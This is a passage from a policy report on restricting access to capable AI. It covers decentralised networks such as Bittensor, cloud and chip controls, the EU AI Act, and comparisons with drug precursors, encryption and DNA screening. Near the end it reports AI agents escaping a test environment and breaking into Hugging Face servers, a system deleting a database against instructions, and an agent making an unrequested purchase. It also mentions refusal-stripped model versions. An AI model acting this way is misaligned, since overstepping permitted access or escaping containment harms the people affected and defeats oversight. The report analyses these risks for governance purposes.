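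Goertzel has long argued that no single company or government should control advanced AI. NuNet, a spin-off project, describes the platform as open to anyone who wants to create, share or sell AI services, and says it aims to become a democratically governed cooperative.

Techopedia concludes that no single entity can take away access to services on SingularityNET, because developers deal with customers directly. That may be true of the marketplace as a whole, but each developer still controls its server and can switch it off or refuse a request. Many developers therefore each control access to one service, and no one is responsible for making them all refuse the same customer.

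Bittensor is a network that pays people to compete at AI work. Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded it in 2019 to adapt the mechanics of Bitcoin to AI, according to Fortune (2025). The network consists of subnets, each a market for one kind of work, such as answering prompts or storing files. Computer owners called miners do the work, and validators score it. The network pays miners, validators and the subnet's creator in its own currency, TAO. According to Taostats, validators also pass requests from outside customers to the miners. Anyone can register a new subnet, and Bittensor says miners must register but don't need a stake, which is TAO committed to the network in return for influence and rewards.

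Steeves wants intelligence to be a commodity that nobody owns and everybody can use, according to TAO Daily, a site favourable to the project. Fortune also quotes the ambition to create a supercomputer bigger than any government or corporation could build.

Customers usually reach a subnet through a company, such as Chutes, which runs one of the largest. Owners of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, register as miners and run open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, while customers send requests to Chutes' API. Chutes' *Terms of Service* (2026) are a contract between the customer and Chutes Global Corp., a company registered in Delaware. The company can close an account, as any other supplier can, and an American court can give it orders. But Khan (2026), in *Last Week in Chutes*, describes the company as only "one service provider on the network" and says the network is meant to outlast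 it. A customer whom Chutes turned away could look for another company offering the same models.

### Who controls Bittensor?

Control of Bittensor is more centralised than its design suggests. Bittensor's *Governance* explains that three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation authorise changes to the network's software, and that TAO holders have no vote on the blockchain. A planned replacement would let up to 32 leading validators and subnet owners block proposals, but the network had not adopted it by mid-2026. The keyholders could presumably change the software to exclude a subnet, but its miners could still run the same open-weight models elsewhere.

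A public dispute over the extent of this control began in April 2026, when Covenant AI, which ran three prominent subnets, left the network. Its founder, Sam Dare, called Bittensor's governance "decentralization theatre" and said Steeves made changes whenever he liked, as quoted in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*. Dare also accused Steeves of cutting off payments to Covenant's subnets. Steeves replied that he had no power to do so and had only sold some of the subnets' tokens, as any holder could. He did not answer the claim that he controlled the three keys, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

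Wealthy holders have also had a good deal of power. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, examined nearly two years of records from 64 subnets. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the staked TAO. In more than half the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could together command a majority. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company. Their data end in February 2025, just before a major redesign, so today's figures may be quite different.

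The power to direct payments or remove a subnet is a poor safeguard against misuse. A majority of stakeholders might cut off rewards to a dangerous service, but they have no obvious financial reason to. When the network is full and someone registers a new subnet, the software removes the established one with the lowest average token price. A harmful service with plenty of paying customers would be safe under that rule.

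### How capable and how widely used are these networks?

The largest model trained in this way so far is Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI trained through Bittensor before the dispute. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that anyone with suitable hardware could take part and that at least 70 participants did, with about 17 contributing at a time. Each participant trained a full copy of the model for about 20 minutes, compressed the resulting changes by a factor of more than 146, and uploaded them. A validator tested which submissions improved the model, and every participant then applied the average of the best ones. The exchange took only 70 seconds per round over ordinary internet connections.

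The finished model has 72 billion parameters and did about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's model, but did somewhat worse on several tests of common sense. That is impressive for strangers working over the internet, but years behind the frontier. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, which are made for data centres rather than hobbyists, and they exchanged their work through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company.

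People with ordinary hardware have trained a much smaller model. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a 40-day run in which 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model called Pluralis-8B. They divided the model into seven stages so that no participant held all of it. The run processed 63% as much text as a conventional cluster would have with the same computing power.

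If nobody holds all of the model's parameters, nobody can publish them, and people can use the model only through the network. The researchers intend this arrangement to keep the model's value with its contributors. It would also preserve a form of structured access, although the contributors would have to agree on whom to refuse.

These networks currently matter more for misuse as places to run models trained elsewhere than as places to train new ones, because GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, is far more capable than either model trained on them. Still, the networks handle little of the traffic. The number of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) processed by Chutes fell by 45% over six weeks in early 2026, and its revenue fell by a quarter. Agar attributes the drop to ending free and loss-making use, and reports that revenue per token rose.

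Outside estimates of Chutes's traffic are lower than the company's own. According to the podcast Own Your Mind, Chutes claimed 160 billion tokens a day in total, but its traffic through OpenRouter, which routes requests to many AI providers, had fallen from 42 billion a day in February to about 7 billion. Asplund (2026), in *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy*, puts OpenRouter's total at more than 3 trillion a day, so Chutes had roughly 0.2% of it. This share excludes customers who use Chutes directly, and the two figures are from slightly different dates.

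Claims about Bittensor's revenue vary even more. BlockEden.xyz says in *Bittensor Just Earned $43M in Real AI Revenue* (2026) that customers paid the subnets $43 million in one quarter. Gaspar, in *State of Bittensor*, gives $17 million a year, but he is counting registration and transaction fees that go to the network. He also reports that several subnets earn more than $1 million a year. Chutes, the largest subnet by market value, was only claimed to be approaching $10 million a year, which is hard to reconcile with $43 million in a quarter for the subnets. Both writers also have incentives to be optimistic, since BlockEden.xyz sells blockchain services and Gaspar discloses that he would benefit from more interest in the network.

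Low usage suggests that most people who want an unrestricted model don't go to these networks for it. The networks could still be dangerous, because a single attacker needs very little capacity.

### Binding the companies that rent out computers

A government that can't regulate every AI provider might instead regulate the suppliers they all depend on. Many providers, for example, rent their servers from cloud companies. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains that a rule the US Commerce Department proposed on 29 January 2024 would require American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report large AI training runs. The rule would also let the department ban or restrict customers from particular places.

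Slack, Duffy and colleagues write in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the rule's definition of a cloud service was wide enough to include proxy services and systems that look up internet addresses. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as still proposed in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy collected in March 2025.

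If the rule took effect, foreign developers could no longer rent American servers anonymously. It wouldn't require checks on American customers, and it wouldn't apply to foreign cloud companies that don't resell an American service or to anyone who owns their machines. If a start-up rents servers and sells access to an open-weight model, the cloud company may know who the start-up is but not who is sending prompts to the model.

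### Binding the supply of chips

Advanced AI chips come from a handful of companies, so a government can influence who gets new ones. That influence extends to providers that no AI law covers, including those that intend to ignore such laws. But a chip can't be limited to harmless uses when it is sold, and export controls don't affect chips that buyers already have. Export controls alone also don't stop a foreign company from renting restricted chips over the internet, so controls on chips and checks by cloud companies depend on each other.

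American policy has recently moved away from a worldwide system of AI chip export controls. PYMNTS's *US Pulls Back Draft Regulation Targeting Global AI Chip Shipments* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft regulation that would have required its approval to export advanced AI chips to any country. The withdrawal did not change existing controls on particular countries.

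Chip controls are better at limiting how many people can use a dangerous model than at keeping it from one person. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that running an open-weight model at scale takes specialised hardware that most people can't afford, usually in large data centres that a government can find. But an attacker who wants to run one copy for a week can rent a few GPUs from almost any provider.

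### Removing models from hosting sites

Most developers publish open-weight models through a few websites, the best known being Hugging Face. If these sites remove a model, casual users may not find it, and companies that care about their reputation will probably stop offering it. The sites can also remove altered versions, such as those of GLM-5.3 that appeared within days of its launch and had been trained not to refuse requests.

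Providers can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. In early 2023, Meta gave the parameters of its LLaMA model only to researchers whose applications it had approved. Within about a week, somebody had shared them through BitTorrent, where users download files from one another, and people kept sharing them after Meta asked websites to take copies down. Removing copies therefore makes a model harder to get and may stop a novice, but someone who can run a large model on a private server can probably still find a copy.

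### What European law can require

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that supplies general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand information, test a model, and require the developer to reduce the risks or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

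The strictest duties apply to models that pose what the EU AI Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add smaller models. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, whether or not they publish the models' parameters. Restricting access is one way to do that, but the Act doesn't require every provider to identify its customers.

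These duties fall mainly on whoever develops a model. A company that runs someone else's unaltered model and sells the answers is probably not its provider under these rules, although it decides which customers to accept. A developer with no European business has little reason to fear a fine, and withdrawing a model doesn't affect copies already downloaded.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on what the White House calls superintelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

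None of these promises covers who may use a model, though an auditor might notice if a company neglected its own rules. Anthropic and OpenAI were already restricting access to their most capable models before they signed. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud companies, did not sign, and neither did Z.ai, Moonshot AI or DeepSeek, whose open-weight models are among the most likely substitutes for a restricted model.

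### Training spread over many small sites

All these controls are easier to apply when one company trains a model in one large data centre. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two other arrangements. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several distant sites, as some leading companies already do. In decentralised training, many people contribute computers without a central coordinator.

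Distributed training could defeat a reporting rule based on size. A developer whose run is three times the reporting threshold could divide it equally among four cloud companies and stay below the threshold at each. New training methods make this easier because the sites can exchange updates less often, in some cases 500 times less often. When the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 across several continents, the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Cloud companies might still detect a divided run by sharing and comparing their records, but Kryś and colleagues think it will be difficult to detect otherwise.

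The developers of some decentralised systems want to weaken control over computing. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) describes decentralised training as a direct attack on the bottleneck that makes AI governable, because networks of small participants could train capable models without a large data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that governments' ability to physically detect frontier training runs could erode within a decade if distributed training keeps growing. It also discusses Mueller's more sceptical view that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over computers in general.

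Kryś and colleagues expect chip controls to remain useful, since spreading a training run over many places doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. It may even increase the number, as the Pluralis run, at 63% efficiency, needed about 1.6 times as much computing power as a conventional cluster would have to train on the same text. Leading companies can also apply any improvement in these methods to far more hardware.

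Controls based on a model's size would have little effect on the decentralised training runs completed so far. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, using the standard rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per training token. That is about a twentieth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. None of the start-ups behind these runs signed the White House accord.

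But a court could identify the runs' organisers. Pluralis's Authorizer program verified each machine's software before admitting it, so the company could have closed the run to newcomers. Covenant's participants depended on Cloudflare and on a validator that chose whose work to include. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues found that no training system had yet achieved full decentralisation, although developers were aiming for it.

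If volunteers manage to train AI by pooling their computers, a court may have nobody it can order to stop. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak. AI training needs much more communication between machines than protein simulation does, so this figure gives only a rough idea of how many people might take part. To shut down a network of that size, governments would have to find and disconnect a large share of its machines, in countries that might not cooperate, while the rest reorganised and kept training.

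## What have restrictions on other widely available components achieved?

Governments and industries have tried to restrict several other widely available components, with mixed results. The best-measured attempt, a 1995 American crackdown on suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients, halved methamphetamine-related hospital admissions, but most of the effect disappeared within 18 months. During the 1990s, export controls kept strong encryption out of many ordinary foreign products but didn't stop people who looked for it from getting it. Many companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, but nobody has measured how much harm this prevents. Most AI tools for biology have no restrictions.

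### Drug precursors

Methamphetamine producers need a precursor, an ingredient they convert into the drug. The usual precursors in the US, ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, are also used in ordinary cold medicines. Companies that sell them are in much the same position as companies that sell low-level AI services, because they sell the same product to many honest customers and a few harmful ones.

In May 1995, the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies that had supplied more than half of the precursors used to make methamphetamine nationally. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) reports that the price of the drug then tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%.

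The price returned to its original level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and arrests took longer, but they approached their earlier levels within 18 months. Someone looking only at price would have judged the crackdown a failure when hospital admissions were probably still lower than before it.

As a rough estimate, if hospital admissions had halved at once and then climbed back steadily over 18 months, the closures would have prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions at the earlier rate. That is a large benefit from closing two companies, even though it didn't last.

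Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, although felony arrests for methamphetamine halved. In the earlier formula for risk removed, u seems to have been high for hospital admissions and low for crime, at least over a few months. Their study relies mainly on timing, because the closures affected the whole country and there was no unaffected market for comparison. But changes this large, soon after the closures, are unlikely to be a coincidence.

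Concentrated supply explains much of the success. In a passage that Shostack quotes in *It's hard to change a market*, Dobkin and Nicosia say the crackdown may be the DEA's greatest success in disrupting the supply of a major illegal drug, and attribute it to a "highly concentrated input supply market". They doubt that the DEA could easily do the same to cocaine or heroin, which have less centralised sources.

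Later restrictions covered retail sales of cold medicines, which have thousands of sellers. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker compared a state that made the medicines prescription-only with a weighted mix of other states. They concluded that such laws can reduce the number of small methamphetamine laboratories in a state, but found no evidence of an effect on the drug's price. They thought use was unlikely to change much because production could move to other states. Similarly, an AI company that restricts its own service while its rivals sell an equivalent would probably see less misuse of its service but little change in misuse overall.

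Reducing the number of home laboratories may still be worthwhile, because they catch fire and contaminate houses. D'Este is also more positive about limits on over-the-counter sales. His estimates imply that a 10% fall in the number of laboratories is associated with about 2% to 3% less crime, and he cites evidence that the limits restricted how far the epidemic grew. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 1995 result, because a lasting restriction on sales may affect crime in ways that a shortage of a few months doesn't.

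Drug producers use up precursors, so closing a supplier affects every later batch, whereas someone who has downloaded an AI model can run it indefinitely without going back to the supplier. The 1995 closures are therefore a better guide to what happens when a few companies restrict a hosted service than to what happens after somebody publishes an equivalent model for download.

### Encryption software

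Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996, US export law grouped encryption software with weapons, and for several years afterwards companies still needed permission to sell strong versions abroad. The government imposed these restrictions so that its intelligence agencies could read foreign communications.

The controls depended on key length. From 1992, the government gave quick approval to mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits (a bit is a single 0 or 1). There are about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible 40-bit keys, and each extra bit doubles the number. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, sold a 128-bit version at home and offered a 40-bit version to foreigners. A machine that could try every 40-bit key in one second would need about 10 billion billion years to try every 128-bit key.

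The permitted 40-bit encryption soon became nearly useless against anyone with access to a university computer room. In August 1995, Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke the encryption on a Netscape message in eight days, using the spare time of about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 machines.

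People abroad could also get strong encryption easily. In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The export rules didn't cover printed books, so in 1997 his company printed the code of a new version, which filled more than 6,000 pages. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

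Users could also repair the weakened products. An Australian programmer, Farrell McKay, wrote a free program called Fortify that gave foreign copies of Netscape's browser full 128-bit encryption. Developers similarly removed GLM-5.3's refusals.

Even if no copies had leaked, foreign companies could have written their own encryption programs, because the mathematics was public. Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the US in 1999, and at least 167 of them used strong methods. In January 2000, the US government let companies sell retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review.

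The controls did delay the adoption of strong encryption. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser, and for about five years the standard browser outside North America came with weak encryption. In 1996, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad. It also thought they had held back its use in the United States, because companies disliked maintaining separate domestic and export versions of a product.

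How much this delay helped depends on the restriction's purpose. An intelligence agency that reads a large amount of foreign traffic gains a lot if most people never change their settings. An AI company trying to stop a few malicious users gains much less, because those users are the most likely to look for a substitute. For them s would be close to 1, as it was for anyone in the 1990s who cared enough to install PGP.

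The delay also caused unintended harm. Encryption protects nearly everyone who uses it, and the controls left foreign shoppers and businesses easier to rob. Some of the weakness remained after the rules ended. In 2015, David Adrian and colleagues found that 8.4% of the million most popular websites still supported a form of export-grade encryption that an attacker could force a modern browser to use.

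Encryption was unusually hard to restrict because a competent programmer could write a strong program from a textbook in a few weeks. A leading AI model takes a great deal of data, computing and skilled work to build, so until someone publishes an equivalent, a restriction on one should hold up better than the encryption controls did. After that, the two cases look much alike, because copying the published model costs almost nothing.

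### Orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order DNA by sending its sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and mails it to them. This saves researchers months of work, but someone might order a sequence from a dangerous virus or toxin, so many companies check both the order and the customer before making the DNA.

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes screening from the point of view of a company that makes DNA to order. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, the company looks into the customer, their institution and their plans for the DNA, then decides whether to make it. Most orders raise no concern, so staff can focus on the few that do.

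A DNA synthesis company has several advantages over an AI provider. It knows what it is about to send, whereas an AI provider has to judge a request whose meaning may depend on the rest of a project. Its customers expect to wait for delivery, so it has time to call a university and ask about an order. Customers also have to place a new order whenever they want more DNA, so the company can refuse someone it supplied before. An AI provider can do the same only while it hosts the model.

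Many suppliers voluntarily screen orders through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common protocol. The consortium has estimated that its own members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Capacity is a poor measure of protection, because it counts all orders equally and only a tiny number could be dangerous.

No one knows whether screening has prevented an attack. A company can count the orders it refuses, but it can't tell how many of those customers meant harm or would have succeeded. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that many novices would fail even with the materials. Screening probably matters more for skilled people, who could use the DNA if they got it.

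### Turning voluntary screening into law

Screening puts careful suppliers at a competitive disadvantage. Gammack says that it delays orders, is expensive to run and sometimes means turning away business, which a less careful competitor may then win. The twenty AI providers in the previous section face the same problem, and it explains why an industry would ask to be regulated. Gammack wants Congress to make screening compulsory and calls the present arrangement largely "an honor system".

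The US government took a step in this direction on 5 November 2026 with a policy that will require anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The policy replaces a 2024 framework, which also applied only to federally funded research and relied on suppliers to vouch for their own screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the change in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

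To qualify, a supplier must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test the suppliers and their software. The software will send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so the policy creates a version of the central reporting body for AI discussed earlier.

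Laboratories that break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole university, which gives universities a strong reason to supervise their staff. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. These machines will generally have to reject any job that verified software hasn't authorised.

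The policy takes full effect only in October 2027. It works through research grants, so it doesn't bind buyers without federal money, and a later president could revise it. Two bills in Congress would go further. The Senate version, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next session.

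Other governments have taken similar steps. The UK published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a biotechnology law that would make checks compulsory, but it has no force unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

These countries may not need a treaty to get similar results. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American requirements could spread screening around the world, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American customers. A government could try the same with AI by requiring the organisations it funds to buy only from providers that check their customers. This would give hesitant providers a commercial reason to check, though it would not affect models that people can download for free.

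### AI tools for biology

AI tools for biology are the closest match to the low-level services Dai and Shah had in mind. Each does one job, such as designing a protein or predicting how a mutation will affect a virus, and hundreds of groups make them. A tool that helps vaccine developers understand an emerging virus could also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

In 2025, researchers at RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index of how useful AI biological tools might be to someone planning harm. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they assessed 57 state-of-the-art tools and rated 13 Red, the top category, indicating high concern. They rated another 15 Amber, meaning those tools should be reviewed case by case.

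The 57 tools in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) come from 24 countries. The researchers chose them from more than 1,100 tools from 76 countries. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. A Red rating is a reason to examine a tool more closely, but it doesn't establish that anyone could build a weapon with it.

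According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 8 of the 13 high-concern ("Red") tools (61.5%) were already fully open source. New government restrictions would come too late for those eight. Of all 57 tools, 47 had at least one open component.

The study of 57 tools found no correlation between how dangerous a tool's capabilities were and how easy it was to get. A sample that small could hide a weak relationship, but a correlation would probably have shown up if developers generally kept their riskiest tools private. Many developers may never have considered whether to restrict access.

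Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including general language models with relevant abilities. Only 3.2% have any documented safeguard, such as restricted access, filters on requests, or the removal of dangerous sequences from the training data. The share is 95% among the leading general language models and 1.4%, or about 17 models, among all the others.

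These figures may be somewhat too low. Epoch AI used language models to extract most of the information from published papers. Its staff checked every safeguard the software found, but they could have missed ones it overlooked. Some developers may also have safeguards that they don't describe. Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* describes an earlier count of more than 360 models. Fewer than 3% had safeguards, though the share was higher among the most capable models. The two counts used different criteria to select models, so comparing them can't show a trend, but neither suggests that safeguards are common.

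People can also undo some safeguards after a model is published. Some developers leave the sequences of dangerous viruses out of the training data, as the makers of the genome model Evo 2 did. Epoch AI points out that if the model's parameters are public, someone can restore a missing ability through further training on suitable data. In that case, leaving the sequences out reduces the risk only to the extent that the data is hard to get and people don't know how to use it.

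### Why biological tools are hard to restrict

Universities produce most of these models, and they publish code and data so that other scientists can check and extend the work. About 58% of the models in Epoch AI's count come with the code needed to run them, and 46% with their training data. 3.8% are available only through an API. Academics who publish everything are meeting the standards of their profession, which rewards them for it.

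Many of the tools also build on the same model. About one in five of Epoch AI's models is a further-trained version of an existing model, and the most common base is ESM-2, a general protein model that Meta published in 2022. At least 58 other models build on it. In Shah's tree, ESM-2 would be a branch near the bottom with dozens of others above it, so restricting it would once have affected much of the field. It would also have blocked a lot of harmless research, and anyone can now download the model.

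Governments can't find these projects by looking for large amounts of computing, as they might with general models. Most of the projects' models have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and even the largest training runs used about a hundredth as much computing as those of the leading general models. Epoch AI thinks a lack of good data limits progress more than a lack of computing does. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* questions whether thresholds based on computing would pick out the dangerous tools. It also says self-regulation is less likely to work here than among the few companies that make leading language models, because many research groups in many countries would have to take part.

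If data are the scarce ingredient, it may be better to restrict them instead. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report from August that recommends protecting biological datasets as well as tools. As Axios notes, some of the same datasets and tools are contributing to current medical advances, so it would still be hard to separate honest users from malicious ones. But a laboratory that has just measured which mutations help a virus spread could still keep its results out of public databases before anyone trains a model on them, which it can't do once the data are public.

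### Managed access

NTI has proposed a middle course between publishing everything and publishing nothing. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) called for a shared platform where verified researchers could use biological tools under supervision, and for written rules about who should get access. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, set out such rules for NTI. They sort tools into four levels of risk, and ask more of users who want a copy of the model than of those who use it through an API:

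| Risk level of the tool | Who may have a full copy | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | The same, if they have a reason to use the tool | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation |
| 4, high | The same, if they have a specific project that needs it | The same, if they have a reason to use the tool |

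A general model that predicts whether two proteins will interact might be at risk level 1. A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new laboratory results would be at level 4. Moving a tool behind an API has the same effect on user checks as lowering its risk by one level, because the host keeps control of the tool.

For a level 2 tool, the developer would check a user's email address and affiliation. For level 3, someone might call the user on video or inspect a government ID, and look for publications or other signs of scientific work. A user who wanted a copy of a level 4 tool would also have to show a grant or other evidence of a project, and the developer might contact a colleague to confirm it. Even these checks are lighter than those of DNA suppliers, who often require signed approval from an institution's biosafety officer for high-risk orders. Carter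 and Butchello accept lighter checks because a design on a computer still has to be made in a laboratory.

Checks on affiliation favour people at rich and well-known institutions. Several of the experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed worried about scientists in poorer countries or at new organisations without a reputation, and one wanted a person rather than software to make the decisions. An API can partly make up for this disadvantage, because running a published model takes skill and expensive computers, and a scientist with neither may find a hosted tool easier to use than one that is free to download.

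The framework's main weakness is that someone has to run it for years. A university group may lose the student who built a tool when she graduates, and few groups can afford staff to interview applicants. NTI therefore asks funders to pay for shared platforms and offer cheap hosting to developers who manage access. Developers would also judge the risk of their own tools, often without help from an expert in biological weapons. If several groups have similar tools, the group most optimistic about the risk may therefore publish its own. Carter and Butchello based their proposals on case studies, interviews and a workshop, and haven't tested whether the checks keep malicious users out.

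Some companies already limit access to biological tools. Google DeepMind reserves AlphaProteo, which designs proteins, for selected researchers. Its AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3 on the company's servers, but only academics and other non-commercial users can get the parameters.

AlphaFold 3 also shows how quickly a substitute can appear. Google DeepMind described the model in May 2024. By November, researchers at MIT had released Boltz-1, which they reported was about as accurate. Anyone, including companies, could use its code and parameters. That gap of about six months is within the range of AISI's estimates for hacking. But Google DeepMind's restrictions protected a commercial product as well as reducing misuse, so other researchers had no reason to avoid building a substitute. They might be slower to copy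 a tool that most of their colleagues considered dangerous.

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) also propose checks on users, in three tiers modelled on banks' rules against money laundering. They argue that filtering a tool's requests and answers works poorly in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence will do. If they're right, classifiers like those Anthropic uses to detect hacking would work less well for protein design, and providers would have to rely more on knowing who the user is.

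General AI models could eventually weaken any such scheme. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) lists creating new biological tools as one of the uses of AI agents that need attention. An agent used this way would be a form of Drexler's development service.

### Comparing the four cases

The cases differ most in how easily people can copy the component, how many suppliers there are, and whether users have to buy something physical:

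| Component | Ease of copying | Suppliers | Physical purchase | Result of restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine precursors in 1995 | Each batch needs new supplies | Two sold more than half | Yes | Large fall in harm, mostly gone within 18 months |
| Encryption software | Almost free | Hundreds of products by 1999 | No | Slower spread in ordinary products, little effect on determined users |
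| Synthetic DNA | Needs a laboratory | Members of one group claim about 80% of capacity | Yes | Widespread checks, with no measure of harm prevented |
| Biological AI tools | Almost free once published | Many laboratories, mostly in universities | Not for the tool itself | Too few restrictions to judge |

A general AI model can move from one row of the table to another. While only two or three companies host the good versions, they can cut off a customer as completely as the DEA cut off the customers of two precursor companies. Once somebody publishes an equivalent, restricting the model is more like restricting encryption software. Most biological tools skip the first stage because their developers publish them at the start.

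It isn't possible to tell from four cases which of these features matters most, because the features vary together. The precursor trade had few suppliers and a physical product, and either could be the main reason it collapsed in 1995. The outcomes also aren't comparable. Thousands of people took methamphetamine every week, so a change was easy to see in hospital records. But attacks with engineered viruses are so rare that the records would look the same whether DNA screening worked very well or hardly at all.

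The value of a delay also differs between drug use and catastrophic attacks. If drug use falls by half for several months, many people avoid a hospital visit even if the market later recovers. Putting off a single catastrophic attack for several months achieves little unless somebody uses the time to prevent it. An AI company therefore can't use the precursor figures to estimate how much a similar delay would be worth.

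The 18-month figure does not transfer to AI either. Drug producers had to find new suppliers and rebuild an illegal trade, but once an AI developer has trained a model, it can supply the whole world in a day. The number of suppliers may also change much faster in AI, as it did for models with advanced hacking ability between April and August 2026.

Checks on physical purchases can still protect people after an AI tool becomes public. Someone who designs a dangerous protein with a downloaded model still has to obtain the DNA and make the protein work in a laboratory, and a supplier may refuse the order. These checks don't stop someone from using a downloaded model to break into a hospital's network, because that person doesn't have to order anything.

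## Would access control prevent accidents as well as misuse?

Checks on customers do little to prevent accidents, because accidents can happen without a malicious customer. Limits on what an AI system can reach do more, since an agent with no access to a hospital's records can't delete them by mistake. But those limits help only if the system can't get around them. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents got out of a closed test environment and broke into the servers of the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

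One control limits which people may use a service, and another limits which services, data and networks an AI system may use while it works for those people. For example, a company might let all its staff use a scheduling agent, and let the agent use the calendar but not the company's bank account.

In the earlier example, the provider's check stopped nine of the 10 malicious applicants among 1,000,000, which could prevent most of the misuse. It also wrongly rejected about 10,000 honest applicants. If every customer is equally likely to have an accident, stopping the nine malicious applicants would prevent less than 0.001% of accidents, while rejecting the honest ones would prevent about 1%, simply because fewer people would be using the service.

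Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, mention two accidents that no identity check would have prevented. One AI system deleted an entire database despite instructions not to modify the code. OpenAI's Operator agent bought something for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option, even though OpenAI had trained it to ask before making purchases. If the first system had been able to read the database but not change it, and the second had lacked a means of payment, neither accident could have happened.

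Customer checks can reduce accidents if they test competence as well as intent. For example, Anthropic's security requirements for Project Glasswing probably excluded some organisations that meant well but couldn't run Mythos safely.

### Least privilege

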